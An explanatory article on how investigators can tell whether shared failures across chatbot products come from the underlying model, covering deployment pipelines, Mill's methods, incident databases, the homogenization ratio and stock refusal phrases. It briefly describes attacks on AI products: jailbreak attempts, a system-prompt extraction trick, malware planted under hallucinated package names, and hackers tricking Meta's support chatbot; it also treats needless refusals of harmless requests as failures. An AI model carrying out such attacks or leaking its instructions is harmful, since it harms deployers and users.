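# When different products built on the same AI model fail in the same way

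## How one model can fail in many products

A foundation model ("the model" for short) is a large, general-purpose AI model that companies use to build many different products. A developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, trains the model and sells access to it. A deployer is a company or public body that builds the model into a product for users. The deployer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). A bank's help desk, a homework tutor and a travel planner can have different makers and different users but get their answers from the same model.

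Products built on the same AI model sometimes fail in the same way. For example, several may refuse to answer the same harmless question or recommend the same wrong dose of a medicine. The model is an obvious possible cause because all the products use it, but the failure can also start in any of the many other components between the user and the model.

### The path of a question

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services. It is run by the Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), an official record of the product, the version on trial in October 2025 used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that ran in Amazon's cloud. One sample question in the record is "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a taxpayer's reference number).

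The user controls little beyond the wording of the question. Users can be vague, leave out the fact that matters, or try to trick the product into giving an answer it should not give (a "jailbreak"). Before the model receives the text, ordinary software searches it for anything that looks like a phone number, an email address or a payment card number. If it finds any, it rejects the question and tells the user. The software treats any unbroken run of sixteen digits as a card number, so it would presumably also reject a harmless reference number of that length.

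If a question passes, the model sorts it into a category, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or something that government guidance can answer. The deployer defines the categories, but if the model picks the wrong one, a reasonable question can get a polite reply that doesn't answer it.

To answer the UTR question, the product then searches a database of about 100,000 government pages, which the deployer has split into roughly 700,000 pieces. A separate Amazon model turns the question into numbers that represent its meaning, and the software looks for passages with similar numbers. The deployer controls this search, and other departments write many of the pages. If the search returns an outdated page, even a good model will write an outdated answer from it.

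The deployer adds its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation and that users normally do not see, to the question and the passages. In GOV.UK Chat, these instructions tell the model to rely only on the guidance supplied. Loose or contradictory instructions cause trouble, and the deployer may not be the only one writing them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a published set of rules for how its models should behave, allows OpenAI to insert messages that outrank the deployer's instructions and that the deployer may not know about.

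The model then receives all this text. The developer controls the model's training, while the Government Digital Service does no training of its own and only chooses which model and version to use. A model can ignore the passages, confidently state something false, or refuse a request it should meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why models depart from their developers' intentions, two of which would apply to any developer. No training covers every situation that arises in real use, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail in a new situation. Every product that uses the model has such a weakness, though it may not show in all of them.

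The draft answer still has to pass a filter. In GOV.UK Chat, another language model checks it for tone, quality and any advice that the product should not give. The deployer added this stage after testers posing as attackers exposed problems that the team did not think it could solve by rewording the instructions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024). Filters can let bad answers through and block good ones. In two pilots, the product's safeguards, including this filter, stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Other deployers use a filter from their supplier. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that checks both the question and the answer for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

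The deployer also controls the last step, displaying the answer. GOV.UK Chat shows links to the pages behind each answer and a reminder to check them. An app that dropped the links or cut off the final sentence could make a sound answer misleading.

Nobody in this chain sees all of it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, borrow the image of a blended soup, in which a bad taste may not come from any single ingredient. They imagine an employer's mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the case a crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. Someone could examine each part of that product separately and miss the problem.

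Outsiders can see the least of what happens inside a product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divide the route into nine layers. In their tests, the same questions produced different scores through APIs and through chat websites. They conclude that a researcher who cannot intervene at particular layers cannot tell whether a change in behaviour comes from a new version of the model, revised instructions or some other component.

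### Four kinds of failure

A refusal is a failure when the request is harmless and falls within the product's purpose. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot fails if someone asks how to dispose of old painkillers and it replies that it cannot help with drugs.

A fabrication is invented content presented as fact, such as a link to a government page that has never existed. People in the field usually call this a hallucination.

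Instructions leak when a product reveals its system prompt. For example, if a customer asks a shop's assistant to repeat everything that came before the first message, the assistant may reveal the shop's private rule on when to offer a discount. Wang and colleagues used publicly circulating versions of the hidden prompts behind several chat products, though they warn that these may be incomplete or out of date.

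Unsafe advice is an answer that could hurt someone who followed it. The *Model Spec* lists an incorrect medication dosage among the errors a model may make.

Each of the four failures can start at more than one stage. A refusal can come from the card-number check, the sorting step, the model or the filter, and the user may see much the same apology each time. If a dose is wrong, the model may have made it up or copied it correctly from a document that contained the error.

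### Why agreement is weak evidence

If several products have different makers, users and safeguards but fail in the same way, the model is probably responsible, because they have it in common.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) named a general version of this idea the component-sharing hypothesis. It predicts that decision-makers who share training data or models will produce more similar outcomes, so that the same people lose out everywhere. In their tests, shared training data reliably had that effect. Results for shared foundation models were mixed and depended heavily on how the builders had adapted the model to each task. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites the work as support for the hypothesis, which is accurate for training data but overstates the evidence for shared models. The study also predates today's chatbots and concerns a different kind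 of outcome. It makes it reasonable to suspect that products built on the same model will fail in the same way, but provides little evidence that they do.

The argument that a shared model causes a shared failure has an old weakness. It relies on what the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement, which takes the only circumstance shared by all cases of an effect to be its cause. Suppose a bank's chatbot and a tutoring product both refuse the same question. They use the same model but different instructions and filters, so this method would identify the model as the cause.

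This assumes that the list of letters is complete, but the two deployers may also share a vendor or a default setting that nobody has written down. Even if the list is complete, the same effect can have different causes in different cases, which Mill called the plurality of causes in *A System of Logic*. The bank's filter may have stopped the question because of a long account number, while the tutor's instructions ruled out any talk of money. The model would then have had no part in either refusal. Mill thought that two cases give "at most only a slight probability in favour of A".

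More cases strengthen the evidence against the model if they are varied. If ten products share only the model and fail in the same way, either the model is responsible or ten separate causes happened to produce the same result, which is hard to believe. Ten products that one agency built from one template are little better evidence than a single product. Mill gave more weight to one case that rules out a rival explanation than to any number that repeat the pattern. An eleventh product that fails in the same way but wasn't built from the agency's template would be such a case.

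According to Mill, we cannot tell from agreement alone whether one thing causes another or both have the same cause. Adding more cases does not remove this limit. If companies in a hurry tend to pick a certain model and also tend to skip the filter, the model and the failure will occur together because both result from the hurry.

Mill's remedy was the method of difference. It needs two cases that are alike in everything except A, where the effect appears with A and disappears without it. Then A was the cause in that instance, or "an indispensable portion of its cause", and other possible causes elsewhere do not matter. Two cases are enough. In practice this means running the bank's chatbot, replacing the model and nothing else, and asking the same questions again. (Since a model's answers vary from one run to the next, each question needs several tries, and the comparison is between rates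 of failure.)

Real products seldom change one part at a time. GOV.UK Chat first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that, over the product's life, the team also replaced its software framework, reworked the document search, introduced question sorting and rewrote the system prompt. Accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, which daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve* attributes to both newer models and the team's own work. The totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

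### What a natural experiment would need

An investigator who cannot swap models inside other companies' products may be able to compare products that already use different models. A comparison like this, which arises from circumstances rather than a researcher's assignment, is called a natural experiment. It can support a conclusion about causes only if whatever determines which product gets which model is unrelated to anything else that affects failure. The products on each side must also face similar questions, and the investigator must count failures the same way on both sides. An outage that moved half of a supplier's customers to a backup model for a week, based only on where their servers were located, would come close to meeting these conditions.

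Comparing products built on different models does not isolate the effect of the model, because deployers choose their models, often for reasons related to how carefully they build. The Government Digital Service accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds per answer in exchange for greater accuracy, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. The same team measured each change against six criteria, invited outside specialists to attack the product and built filters for the model's inputs and outputs. Another deployer might choose the cheapest and fastest model and do none of that. If its product fails more often, a simple comparison will attribute the effect of the missing filters to the model.

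The comparison can also make the better model look worse. A hospital that chooses its model carefully may face much harder questions than a shop, and its failures attract more attention, so the better model receives more complaints. Knowing that deployers choose their models is therefore not enough to determine which model the comparison favors.

### Two tests of cause

We can define "cause" by two tests that an investigator can run. In the model test, the investigator swaps the model, leaves the rest of the product unchanged, and checks whether the failure goes away. In the product test, the investigator keeps the model, changes the product around it, and makes the same check.

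The model and the product can both contribute to the same failure. Suppose an early version of GOV.UK Chat had answered the UTR question with a link to a page that does not exist. Either a model that never invented web addresses or a better product would have prevented this. The Government Digital Service reports that clearer instructions, together with a fixed format for the passages and the answers, led the model to cite the pages it used and avoid made-up links. The bad link required both a model prone to inventing addresses and a product that let one through, so neither the model nor the deployer would be the only cause.

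A failure is inherited when the model already shows it on its own and it reappears in a product. An inherited failure does not clear the deployer of responsibility, because the deployer may still have been able to stop it.

A failure that continues after the model is replaced is harder to interpret. A product needs a model to give answers, so the test result depends on which replacement is used. If the new model invents links as readily as the old one, the failure continues, and the investigator has found a weakness common to both models. The Open Data Institute tested models from several developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on more than 22,000 artificial questions about British public services. It compared the answers with official sources and warned that people could not rely on chatbots for accurate information.

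Both tests can come back negative when the model and the product would each cause the failure on their own. For example, the model might decline a question about painkillers that the deployer's filter also blocks. If testers swap the model, the filter still blocks the question, and if they remove the filter, the model still declines. The user gets an answer only in a trial that changes both at once.

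## Deciding whether failures match, and whether they coincide more than chance predicts

Before asking why several products fail alike, an investigator has to show that they do. Nearly every product built on a language model eventually invents a fact or refuses a harmless question, so finding two that have done so proves little. The investigator has to decide how similar two failures must be to count as a match, then estimate how many matches would occur even if the products were unrelated.

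### Three grades of sameness

Identical wording is the strongest kind of match. If a bank's chatbot and a homework tutor both produce the same odd thirty-word sentence, the sentences almost certainly have a common origin, though it may be a shared filter, template or web page rather than the model. A quick check is to send the same question to the bare model through its API. If the sentence comes back, the model can produce it on its own. Short stock phrases are much weaker evidence, because models from different developers produce apologies in similar words.

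When two products give the same wrong answer, the match is stronger evidence of a shared cause if the question allows many wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, two products that are both wrong must agree. On a question with four options, if the three wrong ones are equally likely to be chosen, two wrong products agree by chance a third of the time. An open question allows so many wrong answers that chance rarely explains a match.

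If two coding assistants recommend the same nonexistent software package, it is reasonable to suspect a common source, but the match could have other causes. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often current models recommend packages that do not exist. Even the model with the lowest rate did so 1,098 times in 39,969 prompts, using 605 different names, so each invented name appeared almost twice on average. Package names follow conventions, so two unrelated models could assemble the same plausible name from the same parts. Attackers exploit these recommendations by registering an invented name and filling the package with malware. The models still suggested some names that had once hosted malware, and unrelated models could have learned such a name from the same old web pages.

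The weakest match is the same type of failure, as when two products both fabricate something. Investigators find more of these matches when they use broader types. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in their US securities filings. The share of incidents that matched a risk the company had disclosed both before and after the event was 44.5% with 24 types of risk, 52% with seven broader types, and 71% with a single category for any harm from AI. Even the 24 narrow types put Tesla's car crashes and its underperforming factory robots under one heading, "lack of robustness".

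For some failures, though, an investigator can compare only the type. Two products that leak their system prompts, for example, will leak different texts because their deployers wrote different instructions. The investigator can still narrow the type by checking whether the same trick works on both products and fails on others.

### Collecting cases from incident databases

One way to find matching failures is to search public records of AI incidents. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, which editors curate from volunteers' submissions, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which software compiles from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor held 9,218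 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm.

The volunteers mostly send in news articles they happen to have read, and 123 named contributors account for 84% of the submissions. An editor then decides whether each article describes a new event or one already on file. The OECD monitor starts from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models then sort the groups about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

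The monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. This is a serious flaw for anyone looking for matching failures, because two records of one event will look like two matching failures. The investigator has to read the articles behind the records and merge duplicates before counting failures, as Allmendinger and colleagues did when they combined three databases into 9,001 incidents.

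Many of the failures that concern an investigator never enter the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm or nearly did. A chatbot's false answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't meet that requirement, and neither does a product's failure to answer. Most needless refusals and leaked system prompts would therefore not be recorded, while an invented court case that a lawyer files with a judge qualifies.

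The rules also include a test for whether two incidents match. Editors may call one incident a "variant" of another if both involve the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. This is stricter than most people's idea of "the same thing happened again". If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the incidents, Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser link, "related incident", and warn that it does not prove a common cause. An investigator should not use the variant label as evidence that two products run on the same model, because an editor has to know that the system is the same before applying it.

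### Who built it and who deployed it

The AI Incident Database has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, so an investigator could in principle find every incident in which different deployers used one developer's technology. But the fields are incomplete. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) ranks the database's deployers by number of incidents, and "unknown" comes fourth with 23, behind Tesla, Facebook and Google.

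"Deployer" also has a wider meaning in the database than is usual in this subject, and can include anyone who intentionally used the system, even an attacker. Allmendinger and colleagues give the example of hackers who tricked Meta's support chatbot into handing over Instagram accounts, and were listed as deployers alongside Meta. The researchers therefore ignored these labels and used the underlying articles to work out who had supplied and who had operated each system.

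They also checked how often a company had supplied only a component, such as the model inside another company's product. Counting those suppliers added just 53 incidents to the 1,901. The figure covers only companies that file with the US securities regulator, so it omits some developers, but it is still surprisingly low given how many products run on rented models. The most likely reason is that news reports name the product but not the model inside it.

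Atherton and McGregor forbid editors from assuming that an unnamed chatbot runs on the most popular model. If editors did so whenever the developer was unknown, they would attribute every anonymous failure to the market leader, and the database would then seem to confirm that its model fails most often. Atherton and McGregor also warn that a system can change substantially between 2022 and 2026 while keeping its name, so two incidents filed under one product name may involve different models.

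The OECD monitor is even less helpful. Its record titled *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* has fields for the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but none for the developer or deployer. OpenAI appears only in the running text.

### Why reported cases mislead

Before a failure reaches a database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record, tell somebody and attract the attention of a contributor or news service. Mengesha and colleagues describe this as a funnel whose losses multiply at each stage. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media will probably reach a database, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't. Atherton and McGregor add that prominent companies are likely to be overrepresented. Those companies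 include the developers of the most widely used models.

The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of its importance. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific contributor often supplies many of the articles on an incident. One such contributor said they stopped adding articles when they found nothing new in them or ran out of time.

Records also differ in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two records for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the twelve concerned individual people. Three others were composite accounts, one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and these three presumably account for almost all of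 the estimated conversations.

Counts of reported failures before and after a new model version are also hard to compare because press coverage changes too. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted coverage into 14 themes and found that some became more prominent over time, while others declined or fluctuated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI adds reports to the AI Incident Database, while familiarity reduces them by making each new failure less newsworthy. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

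### Allowing for market share

Even with perfect reporting, a popular model would appear in most reports because most products use it. Suppose there are 100 products, of which 70 run on model A and 30 on other models. Every product has a 20% chance of a reported failure during the year, whichever model it uses. On average, there would be 20 reports that year, 14 of them involving model A. A newspaper could correctly state that products using model A accounted for 70% of reported failures, and readers would conclude that it is a bad model, though it is no worse than the rest.

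The remedy is to divide the reports in each group by the number of products in that group:

- Model A: 14 reports ÷ 70 products = 20%
- Other models: 6 reports ÷ 30 products = 20%

Now suppose that products on model A have a 30% chance of a reported failure and the others a 10% chance. The expected numbers are 21 reports against 3. Model A's share of all reports has gone up only from 70% to 87.5%, which doesn't look dramatic, yet its products now fail three times as often as the others. (Luck remains a possibility with numbers this small. If both groups had the same underlying rate, a gap this wide would still appear a few times in a hundred.)

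Dividing by the number of products does not correct for uneven reporting. Suppose 40% of the products in each group fail, which makes 28 failures on model A and 12 on the others. If journalists report three-quarters of the failures on model A, because it is famous, and a quarter of the rest, the reported counts will again be 21 and 3. Nobody can tell from the reports alone whether products on model A fail three times as often or their failures are three times as likely to be reported.

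The number of products may also be the wrong denominator, because one product may answer a million questions a day and another fifty. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use the product and how often each use causes harm. They recommend choosing the question in advance. An investigator of medical advice might ask how many of the conversations each month in which users ask these products for a dose give a wrong one. Deployers seldom publish the figures needed to answer that, and public databases do not contain them.

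### Asking every product the same questions

An investigator can avoid most of these problems by asking every product the same questions. The investigator then knows the number of attempts and can record successes as well as failures. The questions should go through the product as a customer would use it, since Wang and colleagues found that scores from a bare API and from a chat website can differ. The investigator should ask each question several times, starting a new conversation each time, and run the tests close together so that no product is updated partway through.

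The test set should include plenty of ordinary questions that nobody picked because of a known failure. If the investigator uses only questions that the bank's chatbot has already failed, they can learn whether the tutor fails them too, but not how often either product fails in general. They need those general failure rates to estimate how many joint failures to expect by chance.

The investigator should also write down what counts as a failure and as a match before seeing any answers. Two people should then score the answers without knowing which product gave them. Careful people disagree about such judgments more than one might expect. When Mengesha and colleagues had several people judge whether incidents fitted a written definition, agreement between raters averaged 0.56 on one topic and 0.68 on another, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

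### The homogenization ratio

Suppose two products each fail 10% of the questions on the test. If their failures are independent, meaning that one product's failure doesn't change the other's chance of failing, they should both fail on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the questions. If they both fail on 4%, joint failures are four times as common as we would expect by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a general measure:

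**homogenization ratio = (observed rate at which all systems fail the same case) ÷ (the systems' individual failure rates multiplied together)**

Poor systems often fail together by chance, so the observed rate of joint failure is divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as expected. A higher ratio means that the systems tend to fail on the same cases, and a ratio of 0 means that they never all failed on the same case.

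The ratio is unstable when joint failures are rare. Three products that each fail 10% of the time would fail together by chance once in a thousand questions. In a test of 200 questions, a single joint failure would give a ratio of 5, and no joint failures would give 0. An investigator should report the number of joint failures next to the ratio.

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether shared components make systems fail on the same people. To test shared training data, they built several small prediction models from loan records and from US census data. They trained the models either all on the same records or each on different records from the same source. The models made almost the same number of errors either way, but those trained on the same records generally failed on the same people more often. In parts of the census results, though, the models trained on different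 records failed on the same people just as often or more often.

The image experiments on shared foundation models went against expectations. The task was to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings and, separately, a necklace. The researchers built some systems on CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and trained others from scratch. The systems trained from scratch had the highest ratio, though they shared no foundation model. The researchers guess that these systems picked up the same quirks because they were trained only on the celebrity photographs, in which case shared data was again the cause.

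Among the systems that did use CLIP, failures overlapped more when the builders left the model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. The same was true of text systems built on the language model RoBERTa. But a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's internal settings unchanged, produced about as much overlap as retraining all of them. So how much of the model two systems share does not by itself predict how much their failures overlap.

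Deployers who use a model through an API often change only its instructions and the software around it. These results suggest that their products might share more failures than products whose makers retrain the model, but the results come from small classifiers, so they are only weak evidence about chatbots.

### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to commercial systems, using data from an audit that ran from 2020 to 2022, before chatbots became common products. The audit covered nine services from Amazon, Baidu, Face++, Google, IBM and Microsoft, three for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The audit used eleven standard sets of test cases.

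In every set, all three services failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For the four sets shown below, the expected rate is the product of the three services' failure rates.

| Test set | Failure rates of the three services | All three failed | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4 |
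| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 |
| Positive or negative text (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 |

The ratios range from 4 to 43, but the overlap is similar in every row, with the other two services sharing between 50% and 59% of the most accurate service's failures. The ratio grows mainly because accurate services would rarely fail together by chance. A ratio of 43 for one group of products and 4 for another is therefore poor evidence that the first group has more in common. It is safer to report the overlap as well.

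Updates did little to remove the shared failures. On average, when a service improved from one year to the next, only about 10% of its improvement came on cases that both its rivals also failed, though these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. Amazon's 2021 service fixed 78 joint failures on WAIMAI but created 78 new ones.

Toups and colleagues expected shared components to be part of the explanation for these results, but they couldn't test this because the suppliers disclosed so little about how they had built the services. They were better able to test a rival explanation, that some cases are simply hard.

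### When hard questions imitate a shared model

Consider three products with different makers and different models, each of which fails 10% of requests. One request in ten is hard, and each product fails a hard request with probability 0.8. On the other nine in ten, each fails with probability 0.022. The overall failure rate of each product is then:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022 ≈ 0.10

Once the difficulty of a request is fixed, the products fail independently of each other. The probability that all three fail the same request is:

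0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.022³ ≈ 0.051

The three products fail together on about 5.1% of requests, even though they share no model. Multiplying their 10% failure rates gives an expected rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so the homogenization ratio is about 51.

The example uses rather extreme numbers. When Toups and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the commercial services, about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average in the best fit. With those figures, three unrelated products that each fail 10% of requests would fail together about 1.1% of the time, which is still 11 times the 0.1% expected if all requests were equally hard. Toups and colleagues thought that a quarter was a lot of hard cases to assume, and they concluded that difficulty explains only part of the overlap.

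Their best evidence that difficult cases make errors coincide came from comparing two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of cancerous or harmless skin growths. The dermatologists' errors coincided even more than the models' did, although the doctors share no underlying model. They may well have learned from the same textbooks, however. On photographs that both doctors judged correctly, the AI models failed together no more often than they would if their errors were independent, but the models' results still clustered on those that both doctors got wrong.

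This suggests correcting for difficulty by grouping the requests by how hard they are and calculating the ratio within each group. In the worked example, the three products fail together on 51.2% of the hard requests, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, so the ratio among hard requests is 1 and the apparent connection disappears. If the products had failed together on 70% of the hard requests, with the same individual failure rates, difficulty could not explain the excess.

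The correction needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the products under investigation. Human judgement is one candidate, but it is imperfect because a question can be easy for people and hard for every current model. In one set of face pictures, the services failed together more often when human raters disagreed about the emotion, but they also failed together on some pictures that nearly all the raters found clear.

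Using other AI models to measure difficulty has the opposite drawback. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement is too much depends on what the researcher assumes independence looks like and on which models and questions are compared. With only a few models, a researcher may attribute all their agreement to hard questions and miss a real connection. If those models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and correcting for difficulty will remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Toups and colleagues left difficulty out of their main measure for a similar reason. An investigator can at least report the ratio with and without the correction, and say who or what decided which questions were hard.

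The grades of sameness also help here, because the ratio counts only whether all the products failed, not what they answered. A hard question about a rare medicine may well lead three unrelated products to give a wrong dose. Its difficulty does not explain why all three give the same wrong dose, unless that dose is a common mistake in medical texts or one that rival models also tend to make. The investigator can therefore recalculate the observed rate, counting a joint failure only when the wrong answers agree, and compare it with the rate for products known to run on different models.

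## Tracing a model's stock phrases in listings, papers and bot accounts

In 2023 and 2024, the phrase "as an AI language model" appeared in shop listings, research papers and posts on Twitter (now X), often because someone had published an answer from OpenAI's ChatGPT without reading it. The phrase is the clearest case of identical wording from apparently unrelated people. Identical wording is the strongest kind of match, so these cases are a good test of how much an investigator can learn from a match.

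### How training produces a stock phrase

A language model first learns to write from a huge collection of text, which contains many ways of saying no. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare different answers to the same request and the developer adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind more often. Unlike a good description of a dresser, a good refusal can be almost the same whether the request was for an insult or a share tip. People can therefore prefer the same polite wording across thousands of different requests, and the model learns to use it.

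*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) reports that when a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT replied with a standard refusal that identified it as an AI language model. It used much the same words when a request was allowed but beyond its abilities, such as reading a particular tweet.

Suppose a seller has a spreadsheet of 10,000 products that need titles. A script sends the model each product's details, asks for a catchy title, and copies the reply into the title column. Another program uploads the finished spreadsheet to a marketplace. If the model declines a request, its refusal comes back as text, just as a title would. Unless the script checks for refusals, the product goes on sale with the refusal as its title. The same thing happens when someone pastes answers from ChatGPT's website without reading them.

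### Listings that cited OpenAI's policy

In January 2024, Amazon was selling a dresser whose name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request it goes against OpenAI use policy". Tangermann, in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, found similar notices on outdoor seating, a bicycle bag, a bamboo lounger, a recliner and what looked like a piece of hose. The hose's listing included the reason for the refusal, that the task required trademarked brand names. In another listing, for a set of outdoor chairs, the model had written the text but the seller had not filled in blanks labelled "task 1", "task 2" and "task 3". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 625* also lists lawn chairs and religious texts.

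ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* also reported the phrase on eBay, where a seller with 360,000 listings had used it in one title, and Business Insider's *Amazon has been listing products with the title* (2024) mentioned similar wording in posts on X. Amazon removed the listings that journalists had asked about. It said that it requires sellers to provide accurate information and was "further enhancing our systems".

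None of these reports established whether the sellers used OpenAI's API or pasted from ChatGPT's website. There are signs of automation, since 360,000 listings are too many to write by hand. The dresser's name also ended in "-Brown", as if software had attached the colour to whatever text it was given. Another title included the model's statement that it could not complete the task "without the initial input", as one would expect if a script had sent an empty field. But a seller could also have pasted ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet and used ordinary software to upload it. The OECD monitor's record lists OpenAI's chatbot as the system involved, but an AI wrote that explanation, presumably from the same news coverage.

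The number of independent sellers is also unclear. The refusals on the dresser, the recliner, the lounger and the hose all run two clauses together, as in "this request it goes against", without an "as" or a full stop between them. ChatGPT usually wrote grammatical sentences, and the version that ChannelX quotes includes the "as". A listing tool that several sellers used might have dropped the word, or one business might have been trading under several names. In either case, the listings would share more than a model. The model may also have written it that way each time, perhaps because the sellers' instructions asked for short titles.

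The AI Incident Database groups all the listings under one incident number and names "Amazon sellers" as the deployer. Anyone counting incidents would therefore count one failure, however many businesses were involved.

### The fox8 accounts

Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" in posts from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of those accounts by hand. Of these, 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT or sharing someone else's quotation, and the other 24 looked like bots, which are accounts run by software.

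Many of the likely bots linked to the same three websites. The researchers collected every account in their search results that linked to them, 1,140 in all, and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. The owner had registered the three addresses within two days of each other in February 2023, and all three led to the same server. The accounts also followed one another in an unusually regular pattern and used stolen selfies to look like real people.

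So although 1,140 accounts used the phrase, they probably had one operator and one set of software, and they count as roughly one product.

Yang and Menczer sorted 1,205 of the network's tweets that gave the model away:

| What led to the telltale phrase | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A request for harmful or hateful content | 980 | 81.3% |
| A task beyond the model's abilities | 148 | 12.3% |
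| Other forbidden content, such as investment advice | 49 | 4.1% |
| A cheerful message that happened to mention being an AI | 23 | 2% |
| Other | 5 | 0.4% |

These shares do not show what the operator mostly asked for. Yang and Menczer point out that forbidden requests are more likely to produce the phrase, while ordinary ones go undetected.

The bots in the first row malfunctioned, but they did not inherit the fault from the model. The operator wanted abuse, and the model refused to write it, as OpenAI had trained it to do. The operator's software then posted the refusal.

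Without the phrase, the accounts would have been hard to find. Botometer, a program for detecting bots, missed nearly all of them. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, gave their tweets scores near zero, even those that contained the phrase. OpenAI's detector did better on tweets with the phrase but was unreliable on the rest. When Yang and Menczer used it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it labelled 815 as bots. They then examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. These were the tools of 2023, but the results explain why investigators have relied so much on a few phrases that bot operators carelessly left in.

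### Phrases in research papers

Academic authors are more likely to be unrelated users. They work in different fields and countries, and a single script is unlikely to have written papers for all of them.

Artur Strzelecki, of the University of Economics in Katowice, searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to". After excluding papers that mentioned ChatGPT and checking the rest by hand, he had 1,362 articles up to September 2024, according to *This is not how generative AI should be used in research* (2026), a post on an economics blog. Of these, 89 were in journals covered by the main citation indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, and 64 of those were in journals ranked in the top quarter of their field. Each had got past any co-authors, the editors and usually several reviewers.

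The 89 articles are about one in 28,000 of the articles in Scopus. A separate public collection contained 768 suspected cases when its keeper analysed it, and publishers had corrected very few of them. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would count some articles twice.

Strzelecki's manual check matters because a search for the phrases alone also finds many papers that use them legitimately. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (2024) looked at ten articles containing "Certainly, here is" and found that eight were about ChatGPT, so the phrase was appropriate. The news service Science in Poland reports that some of the phrases also appeared occasionally before ChatGPT existed, mostly in studies that quoted conversations.

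Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* counted "as of my last knowledge update" once in papers from 2020 and 136 times in papers from 2022, but could not separate papers written with AI from papers about it. The 2022 count is also odd because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, which left a month for those papers to be written and published. Some of the databases may have recorded the wrong year.

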